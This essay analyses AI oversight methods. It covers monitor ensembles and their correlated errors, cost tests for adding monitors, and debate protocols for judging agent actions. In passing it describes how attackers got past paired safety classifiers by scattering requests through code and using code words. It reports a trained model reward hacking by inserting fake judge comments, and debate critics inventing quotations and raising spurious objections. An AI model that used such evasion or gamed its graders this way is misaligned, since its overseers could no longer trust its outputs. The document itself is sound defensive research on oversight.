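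Faster chips don't solve this problem. A monitor that runs ten times as fast can do more analysis of the same actions and incomplete reasoning, but it can't read a plan that the agent never wrote down. AISI considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. An operator who upgrades an agent should therefore measure the monitor's miss rate again, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

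## Adding monitors to an ensemble

When one monitor misses too much, an operator can add more with little extra delay. In the earlier worked example, five parallel monitors took as long as one but cost five times as much. The number to run therefore depends on cost and accuracy.

The rule for combining verdicts affects how often a check is late. Suppose one call in a hundred is slow and slowdowns are independent. If the operator needs all five verdicts, about 5% of checks will be late. If three matching verdicts are enough, a command that all five monitors would allow is late only when at least three calls are slow, which happens about once in 100,000 checks. A majority vote can therefore be late less often than a single monitor.

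### Majority votes

Suppose each of five monitors gives the wrong verdict on 20% of items, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to pick which three or four monitors err.

Now suppose that in half of all cases the five monitors are all right or all wrong together. The ensemble errs 20% of the time in those cases, as a single monitor would, and 5.8% of the time in the rest. The overall error rate is about 13%, so the four extra monitors remove only about a third of the errors.

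| Monitors | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, one shared verdict in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 11.0% |

With shared verdicts, the error rate cannot fall below 10%, however many monitors the operator adds. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses a similar model, with some questions that every member of the ensemble gets wrong. Any rule that selects one of the members' answers also gets those questions wrong, so its error rate cannot be lower than their share of all questions.

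Majority voting also helps only if each monitor is usually right. If each monitor misses a subtle kind of harm 60% of the time, a majority of five independent monitors will miss it 68% of the time, because the monitors that detect it are usually outvoted.

### Blocking on any flag

Suppose five monitors make independent errors and a single flag is enough to block an action. If each monitor misses a subtle harm 60% of the time, all five miss it about 8% of the time. For a harm that each misses 20% of the time, that rate falls to about 0.03%.

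False alarms add up, though. Five independent monitors that each flag 0.4% of harmless actions together flag

1 − 0.996⁵ ≈ 2%

In a session with 200 harmless actions, the expected number of false blocks rises from 0.8 to 4.

Shared errors make this rule much less effective. If the monitors again act as a single monitor in half of all cases, the ensemble misses 10% of harmful actions instead of 0.03%, and it still wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless ones. Compared with using one monitor, the operator gets half as many misses but three times as many false alarms, and pays five times as much.

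One remedy is to send flagged actions to a more expensive check instead of blocking them. Sending on 2% of actions is a low rate for a staged system. Another remedy is to make each monitor less sensitive. To keep the ensemble's false positive rate at 0.4%, each independent monitor could flag only about 0.08% of harmless actions, so it would miss more harmful ones. Ensembles and single monitors should therefore be compared at the same overall false positive rate.

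### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models' errors overlap a lot, which makes large ensembles less attractive than they would be if errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

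Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, and checked them against the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. Nine judges come to 2.2 effective votes, and at this correlation even an unlimited number would stay below 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

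The formula measures how much information the votes contain, not how accurate the majority is, but the panel's accuracy was disappointing too. It beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and trailed it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the other three. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a wrong answer often got the most votes.

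An operator needs labeled examples to find out whether a monitor works, and can use the same examples to pick the best member of the panel. An operator without any might still prefer the panel.

### More capable models share more of their errors

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy.

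The same paper also found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A large Qwen model, for example, judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. This suggests choosing a monitor that makes different mistakes from the agent as well as from the other monitors.

The trend has continued with newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Five small open models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

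This doesn't make the small models a better ensemble. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two overseers make the same error. If both err at rate *m*, it reduces to

shared error rate = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The formula gives the following results for the average figures from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim:

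| Pair of judges | Error rate of each | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small open models | 34% | 0.20 | 16% |
| Two frontier models | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% |

The frontier models share a larger part of their errors, but they make so few that both are wrong at the same time much less often. A second frontier judge would disagree with about 40% of the first one's errors, which is useful but far below the 92% expected if their errors were independent.

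The accuracy advantage was much smaller on safety. Asked which of two responses was safer, the three frontier judges averaged 71% accuracy, their errors had a correlation of 0.60, and their majority vote scored 68%. With only 300 pairs, the drop from 71% to 68% could be chance, but voting clearly didn't help much. All these tests used fixed questions or pairs of responses, so the correlations could be higher or lower for monitors that watch agents.

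### Combining different methods

The best results come from pairing monitors that work in different ways. While developing Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues tested several pairs on recorded attack attempts, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Combining a small language-model classifier with a very small one improved modestly on either alone, while combining the small classifier with a probe worked substantially better.

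The probe's scores also correlated less with the small classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested it on, which inflates the results somewhat, but a plain average did almost as well for the best pair.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that adding a language-model monitor to a probe improved results even when the monitor alone performed worse than the probe.

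But probes aren't independent. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes on 15 open models and found that errors by probes on different models were at least as correlated as errors in the models' text answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). An operator who already has a probe and a classifier shouldn't expect a similar gain from a second probe.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared a language-model judge with a telemetry monitor that does not analyze meaning. The monitor learns from healthy runs what an agent's steps normally look like, including their wording, tool use and errors. It raises an alarm when a run becomes too hard to predict, and takes less than a millisecond per step.

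The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases of context corruption, in which faulty content had entered the agent's working material. The telemetry monitor caught all the context corruption in the same set of runs.

The telemetry monitor caught goal drift too, detecting 66% to 86% of it in four of the five collections that contained any. It was much weaker on corrupted content elsewhere, catching at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. The two methods complement each other, but how well depends on the agent and its tools.

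Dubey also wrote simple programs that recompute any total the agent reports and confirm that it made every required tool call. The unchanged programs caught 93% of failures in 120 later runs and raised no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. This works only where correct behavior is easy to specify, but in those cases another language model would be a poor use of money.

### What other kinds of variety cost

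| How the members differ | Cost | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples of one model | One call each, with a shared cache | Weak |
| Different prompts for one model | One call each, with a shared cache if the transcript comes first | Weak |
| Different model families | One call each, with a separate cache for each model | Modest |
| A large and a small model | Little more than the large model alone | Mixed |
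| Different inputs | One call each, sometimes with less to read | Thin, and it can backfire |
| Different methods | Little to run, but some need training for each agent or model | Strongest |

Repeated samples from one model mostly contain the same errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of a model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In Chen's tests, errors correlated at 0.80 between samples of one model and at 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Combining three votes from different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three votes from one model.

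Similar accuracy among an ensemble's members matters. Chen also tested all 455 groups of three from 15 models of unequal accuracy. On harder questions, the average group scored 10 points below its best member, because weaker models outvoted the strongest one.

Rewording the prompt does little to stop judges from making the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim gave each small model two quite different prompts and found that judges with different prompts shared as many errors as judges with the same one. Asking judges to reason before answering didn't help either. When Kohli did this with all nine judges, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

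Mixing model families helps less than people often assume. With one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate of shared errors didn't fall at all. By their formula, if two monitors each miss 20% of harm, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 helps about as much as lowering each monitor's miss rate from 20% to 17%. So an operator should not accept a noticeably worse monitor just because another company made it.

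A large and a small model are more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and small open judges. A group of six frontier and five small judges scored 71.3% on the safety comparisons, compared with 68% for the three frontier judges, but on general quality it scored 91.5% to their 93.3%. Adding GPT-6 Luna to a GPT-6 Astra monitor raises the cost by only 1%, but Luna should probably not get an equal vote.

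Giving each monitor a different part of the evidence can weaken all of them. Attackers exploited this in Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, getting past the request classifier by scattering a request in fragments through a block of code, and past the response classifier by having the model answer in code words. It might be more promising to pair a monitor that reads everything with one that, like auto mode's classifier, doesn't see the agent's explanations. There is little direct evidence on how much such a pair would catch.

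The simplest alternative to using a variety of monitors is to use one better monitor. At the prices given earlier, five GPT-6.1 Sol monitors cost $30 per 1,000 checks, the same as one Astra monitor. Since the best single judge often matched or beat the panel, the operator should test Astra alone before building an ensemble of Sol monitors.

### Ensembles sold for answer quality

Several products already query multiple models at once, but they do it to write better answers. In OpenRouter's Fusion, a panel of models with web access answers in parallel, a judge lists where the answers agree, conflict or leave gaps, and a model writes the final answer from that analysis. Perplexity's Model Council works similarly with three models (Castellano, *What is Model Council?*). It comes with a subscription that costs $200, according to AI CERTs.

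These products can improve answers. According to Data Science Dojo's *OpenRouter Fusion API*, a panel of cheaper models scored 64.7% on a test of research reports, while GPT-5.5 alone scored 60.0%. LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* reports that three models together solved 14 of 21 programming tasks, while one model solved 9. LiteLLM sells the software, and some of the gap could be luck because there were so few tasks.

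These ensembles are also slow and expensive. The only figure for response time comes from Hacker News users, cited in Quimby's *OpenRouter Fusion vs Claude Fable 5*, who reported that the ensemble was seven times slower than a single top model and cost four times as much. The panel's models run in parallel, but the judge can't start until they finish, and the final writer can't start until the judge finishes. LiteLLM's test cost about $92, or $4.36 per task. More than three quarters of that went to Claude Fable 5, which both proposed answers and combined them. The two additional models together cost only $21.

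A delay like that may be fine for a research report, but it would be too long for most blocking checks. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes a similar feature meant only for requests that justify the wait.

The quality gains also don't carry over to oversight. Claude Opus 4.8's score on the research test rose from 58.8% to 65.5% when Fusion combined it with itself. Two attempts at a report can turn up different facts, which a writer can merge into a better report. But when monitors give yes-or-no verdicts, the final verdict has to be one that some member already gave. Oversight also has to deal with attackers who look for inputs that fool every member, and with harm so rare that most flags are false alarms.

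### When to stop adding members

A new monitor is worth adding only if it catches enough of the harmful actions that the existing ones miss. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and each harmful action that goes undetected costs $10,000. The operator is considering an Astra monitor at $30 per 1,000 checks. It would catch five harmful actions that the current ensemble misses, but it would also raise 2,000 new false alarms that cost $1 each to review.

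The monitor provides a benefit of $50,000 and costs $32,000, of which $30,000 is for checks and $2,000 is for new false alarms, so it is worth adding. It would not be worth adding if it caught only three additional harmful actions. A Luna monitor with the same number of new false alarms would cost $2,300 in total, so one additional catch would justify it.

The operator can estimate these numbers from logged traffic without slowing the product:

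1. Run the candidate on old items as a delayed check, at batch prices, with the threshold it would have in production.
2. Pick out the items that the candidate flags and the current ensemble lets through.
3. Have people review those items. Each one is either a new catch or a new false alarm.
4. Run known attacks through both as well.
5. Lower the threshold of an existing monitor until it raises as many new false alarms as the candidate does. If it then catches just as much, the candidate isn't needed.

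Reviewers only need to label the log items on which the candidate and the ensemble disagree, because the others can't change the decision. If the ensemble decides by majority, they only need to label items where the new vote changes the result. Adding one member to an odd-sized ensemble also makes ties possible, so the operator has to decide in advance how to treat them.

If the candidate catches nothing new among 100 harmful items, the true share of new catches could still be as high as 3%, almost enough to justify the Astra monitor in the example. Testing on known attacks can also mislead, because it favors monitors trained on similar attacks.

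Before testing combinations of monitors, the operator can use Chen's limit to see whether any could help. Suppose the best monitor misses 20 of 200 known attacks, and 14 of those also get past every other candidate. No way of combining their verdicts can catch more than six additional attacks. Chen warns against estimating the number of shared misses from pairwise correlations. On a set of math problems, all 67 models failed together on 17 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations predicted 2.3%. Some of the 17 may be grading errors, but counting shared misses directly is easy and avoids the risk of underestimating them from correlations.

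New catches by themselves don't guarantee a better system. Dubey ran two telemetry monitors on 1,002 failures that the experimenters had planted:

| Caught by | Failures |
|---|---|
| Both monitors | 372 |
| Only the first | 273 |
| Only the second | 57 |
| Neither | 300 |

The first monitor alone caught 645 items, and adding the second could raise the total to 702. But a detector that learned to combine their scores caught only about 600. The last step before deployment should therefore be to test the complete ensemble, with its final rule and thresholds, on items not used to choose them.

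Measured error rates matter for the same reason. Dubey first estimated the benefit of adding a judge by assuming it would catch 90% of failures. The real judge caught 55%, and the share of failures the combined system could detect, relative to judging every step, fell from 82% to 43%.

The same test can show which existing members to remove. Kohli's panel had nine judges, and dropping any one of six of them made the majority vote more accurate.

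## Running a debate

In a debate, one model criticizes another's answer, so a judge may notice a mistake that it would have missed alone. Debates take longer than ensembles, so they have to catch more mistakes to justify the extra time.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

The argument for debate rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater with a false answer has to defend all of it, while its opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim holds, a judge can recognize the winner without being able to answer the question.

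"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a vacation. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply left that could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents consider decisive, rather than a full list of advantages and drawbacks.

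In mathematics, debate can let a weak judge settle a claim that would take too many steps to check directly. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million (there are 78,498), and the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to state how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her two counts add up to 80,000, at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. They repeat this with the half Bob picked, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A range of one billion would need only about 30 rounds.

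This works if both debaters play perfectly, but training may not produce such debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems by weaker people or models, should center on learning.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge saw only six pixels. It recognized 59.4% of digits when the pixels were random, but when the debaters chose them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Unlike a language model, which can invent evidence, these debaters couldn't lie about a pixel.

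### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

In early tests with language, debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges who heard two human debaters answered 84% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for judges who heard a single consultant. With AI debaters and consultants, the advantage disappeared, and judges answered 78% correctly after debate and 80% after consultancy. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotes.

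As Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a team led by Akbir Khan showed in 2024 that debates between stronger models improved the accuracy of weaker judges who couldn't see the text. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when judges had all the information the debaters had, debate did not consistently beat having the judges answer on their own.

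That less favorable setting is closer to most monitoring, because a judge evaluating an agent's command can usually read the same transcript as the debaters. Debaters may help more when the transcript is too long for the judge's context window, because they can quote the step that matters.

### One critique instead of a full debate

Elasky and colleagues tested debate in May 2026 as a way to label training data. A stronger model solved a problem, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In consultancy, only the solver argued for its answer. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic and chose whether to agree with the solver.

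Each judge's score is its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. The table shows how many points out of 100 each judge gained with a critic.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
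| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that gained, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the correct ones. The extra computing doesn't explain the gain, at least in programming, where adding a second consultant, which also argued for its own solution, didn't close the gap.

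Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Both conditions failed in the two pairs that gained nothing. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the team reviewed. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarized what the critic said. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but an operator can easily test for both conditions before deployment.

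Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. An operator can therefore use the two-call version, with just a critic and a judge.

Even the judge may be unnecessary. In the pairs that gained, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own score, so an operator who trusts the critic could use it directly as the monitor and make one fewer model call. The judge is useful only if the operator doesn't trust the stronger model, for instance because the critic is a copy of the agent and might hide its misbehavior. Elasky and colleagues didn't test that case, since their critics were free to give their own assessments.

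### How people and AI models judge debates

Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The team ran five experiments with 507 people recruited online, each of whom judged one debate or consultancy. About half began with a mistaken view of the topic.

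The table shows judges' accuracy before and after they read a debate. The AI judges had no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Before | After | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
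| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. It also made Claude Sonnet 4 significantly worse, so that model's trouble wasn't specific to debate.

The gain for people is encouraging, but their final accuracy was only 57.6%. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, too few to rule out guessing. Every commercial model in the table did better before reading the debate than people did afterwards. Carro and colleagues think the models had probably learned the relevant facts in training, which left little for the debate to add. The results therefore suggest that debate helps judges who lack information, but they don't support replacing a good AI judge with a person.

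The changes for the commercial models also involve few verdicts. Each model judged at most 200 debates, so a change of six percentage points is about a dozen verdicts. All of these models are now old, and their successors may respond differently.

Panels of human judges did better than individuals. When groups voted after reading the debate, their accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not measurably improve accuracy.

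Panels of AI judges gained less. Carro and colleagues put false beliefs in some judges' instructions, so accuracy started near 50%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8%, which could be chance, and seven copies did no better than three. When three copies had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges who alone held the correct answer gave it up more often than judges who alone held the wrong answer corrected theirs.

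Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models did improve through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. But those judges also had different personas, so the gain may not come from mixing models. Discussion also adds three rounds that must run one after another, while votes can run in parallel. Voting is the better starting point for an operator who wants a panel.

### The problem of obfuscated arguments

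In the prime-counting example, Bob could always find the half of the range where Alice's count was wrong. A dishonest debater can choose claims for which nobody can find the part that is wrong.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime and learn that it isn't, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can only guess which. If he guesses wrong, the judge sees him attack a true statement. The same could happen with complicated code that contains a bug neither debater can locate.

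*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols that let an honest debater win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent who uses vastly more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. For code, that would mean documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance.

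Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the method of narrowing down a disagreement but change what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
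4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains points only if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error. If one of her ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't exploit this because she doesn't know which one is false either. Bob therefore only has to be reasonably uncertain about which subclaim is false, and no longer has to find it.

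The method works only for arguments that can survive small errors. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a few flawed studies don't change the majority. But a single wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof. When Alice can't find a robust argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. In monitoring, that would cause a false alarm, not a miss.

These results are purely theoretical. A July 2026 revision corrected an error that the original definition of a robust argument had introduced into the main theorem.

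### How many rounds a debate needs

An argument with a million steps takes about 20 rounds if Alice divides it in two each time. Dividing it in ten would take six rounds, but Bob would have much more to estimate. The theorem's upper limit on his computing includes a factor of 2^(3*q) for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Bob may need less computing than that, but the limit suggests that operators can't avoid long debates simply by dividing claims into more parts.

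More rounds also make training harder. The number of debates needed before the model gets a useful training signal grows in proportion to *ρ*^*d*, where *d* is the number of rounds and *ρ* measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. In the drug example, where *ρ* is 4, six rounds would require about 4,000 debates, and 20 rounds about a trillion.

Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals are useless is consistent with this theory. Their judges could check a criticism directly, for example by stepping through a program with the input that the critic said would break it. Further rounds become useful when the criticism itself is too hard for the judge to check.

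### Labeling training data

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly for training. A model that has learned to win debates honestly can answer users directly, so they don't have to wait for a debate.

The best evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard math problems, rewarding it according to a weaker model's verdicts on its answers. The weaker model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

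Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. It inserted fake judge's comments into its answers. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. That gain is modest, but accuracy then held steady, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

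The critic also learned to cheat. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. The team had to limit it to 150 words, which also stopped it from explaining subtle errors properly. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations. A rebuttal from the first model helped the weakened judge, although it had made no difference with the normal one. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which the DeepMind team discusses, training raised accuracy but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

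Adding a critic needn't make judging take much more compute. The judge voted eight times on each answer with or without a critic. Even at 500 words a vote, that is more than 5,000 tokens, while a 150-word criticism adds 200 tokens plus the critic's hidden reasoning. The larger drawback is slower learning, because half of each training batch went to the critic and the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

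Fast chips would mostly waste money here. A developer can run thousands of debates at once in large batches, which cut the cost per token about thirtyfold in an earlier example. Each debate must finish soon enough not to delay the next training update, but it doesn't need to finish within seconds. Labeling is the most promising use of debate so far, although the evidence for training covers only mathematics. Persuasive but false arguments may be more likely to win on tasks without clear answers.

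### Judging rare, costly actions

There appears to be no documented production use of debate for oversight. The systems that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI describe use probes, classifiers and reasoning models, usually in stages. An operator who wanted to use debate to check an agent's actions would therefore have to rely on estimates and on research into other tasks.

The table below applies the earlier time formula to the lengths from the experiments, with 0.3 seconds of overhead per call. The 3,000-word judgment is what the DeepMind judge wrote at the start of training without a critic. The last row assumes 20 rounds of two calls in series, then one final judgment, with 300 tokens per call. The times exclude hidden reasoning and reading the input.

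| Debate | Steps in series | 50 tokens/s | 300 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150-word criticism, 200-token verdict | 2 | 8.6 s | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |
| 150-word criticism, 3,000-word judgment | 2 | 85 s | 15 s | 6.2 s |
| Three simultaneous rounds of 100-word speeches, 200-token verdict | 4 | 13 s | 3.2 s | 2.0 s |
| Prover-estimator debate, 20 rounds | 41 | 258 s | 53 s | 29 s |

Even the shortest debate slightly exceeds the one-second budget for an ordinary agent step. But an operator could reserve debate for the few actions that cheaper monitors flag and that would be hard to undo. A large purchase that could wait ten minutes for a manager's decision can wait for any debate in the table. Fast inference does matter for a deployment that somebody is watching, because it cuts the time for a criticism with a careful judgment from 85 seconds to about six.

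In that version, the judge is the weaker model and writes most of the text, so an operator can run the critic at 300 tokens a second and a small judge on a specialized chip at 3,400. The whole check takes about 2.4 seconds instead of 15. The small model that reaches this speed has 31 billion parameters, about as many as the Qwen judge that benefited from a critic, but whether the small model would judge as well needs testing.

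Real debates may take longer than these estimates. *Multimodal Collaborative Debate for Zero-Shot Time Series Reasoning* (2026) reports an average of 71 seconds and 3.3 cents per item for a system in which several agents, some using tools, analyze data with GPT-4.1 mini. It recommends the system for offline analysis. In *RedDebate* (2025), in which models debate to make their answers safer, one additional agent wrote about 111 tokens per turn and took 3.1 seconds.

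The main obstacle to this use is now a lack of evidence, not speed. None of these experiments tested whether debate helps a judge recognize a harmful action by an agent. Harmful actions are rare, and a critic rewarded for finding fault will also object to harmless ones. Late in the DeepMind training, the critic rarely conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. If 980 of 1,000 actions are harmless, the judge might have to dismiss 980 objections. A critic that is free to agree is a better choice here.

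The operator should compare the critic alone, the judge alone, and the judge with the critic's comments as monitors on the same logged actions. If the judge with comments doesn't catch more harmful actions than the better of the other two at the same false positive rate, the debate isn't worth running. An operator who keeps the judge because they distrust the critic should also instruct some critics to defend harmful actions and measure how often the judge believes them.

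*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together, rather than as opponents, to reduce a disagreement to a simple point that the judge can verify. It recommends this particularly when the judge is much weaker than the models it oversees.

### Debates with a human judge

A debate in Carro and colleagues' format has up to 600 words, which take a person two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The models take about nine seconds to write the speeches at 50 tokens a second and 1.4 seconds at 750. A 15-fold increase in output speed therefore shortens the total writing and reading time by less than 5%.

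Most of the cost of running a debate is also human time. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a persuasion study in which people debated a language model, a debate took participants 15 minutes on average. The tokens cost less than half a cent even in the most expensive version. At $20 an hour, the participant's 15 minutes would cost $5, about a thousand times as much.

People also bring expectations that are missing from an experiment with evenly split beliefs. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 participants that a model was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it, which made them more accurate when it was wrong but gave them no overall advantage. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in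 them, even the wrong ones.

Someone who reviews an agent's commands knows that nearly all of them are harmless, so the reviewer is probably even more tempted to approve them. Asking reviewers how confident they are can partly help. In Carro and colleagues' study, 61% of participants' judgments after the debate were correct, but accuracy rose to 75% for the 28% of judgments that participants rated at 85 or more out of 100 for confidence. An operator could keep an action blocked unless the reviewer is confident that it is safe, but most harmless actions would then need another check.

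A different protocol could reduce how much people have to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of cross-examination in which Alice writes down every step of a calculation and Bob names one step that he considers wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and three to check it.

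Fast inference would help with this version because Alice has to write so much. A million tokens take five and a half hours at 50 tokens a second, but 22 minutes at 750. But the result applies to formal calculations, and a reviewer may need a lot of context to judge one step of an ordinary argument. Until someone tests the method with people, human-judged debate suits a few important decisions that can wait several minutes.

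### Would better-trained judges change the result?

Judges in most of these experiments had not been specially trained to judge debates, so the disappointing results might be due more to the judges than to debate itself. Carro and colleagues note that the task may be unfamiliar to models trained to answer questions directly. Irving and colleagues expected from the start that some people would judge better than others and that practice or better instructions might help.

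The strongest support for this view comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which tested models of different abilities in four games where one side tries to get past an overseer. In the main debate test, which used three rounds per debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly more persuasive debaters. If that pattern holds, improving the judge helps even when the debaters improve too.

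Their best-known estimates are less encouraging. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player 400 points behind would expect to win about 9% of the time. They estimated that an overseer 400 points behind in general ability would succeed in 51.7% of debates and 10.0% of the time when looking for hidden backdoors in code. A judge guessing at random would succeed in 50% of debates, so the higher figure doesn't show that debate works much better.

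A better judge may also benefit less from debate. Elasky and colleagues found gains only where the critic was better than the judge at assessing solutions, and training that only makes the judge more capable narrows the critic's advantage. Training the judge to check criticisms would be more useful, since the judges in the two unsuccessful pairs did much less checking once they had seen a critique.

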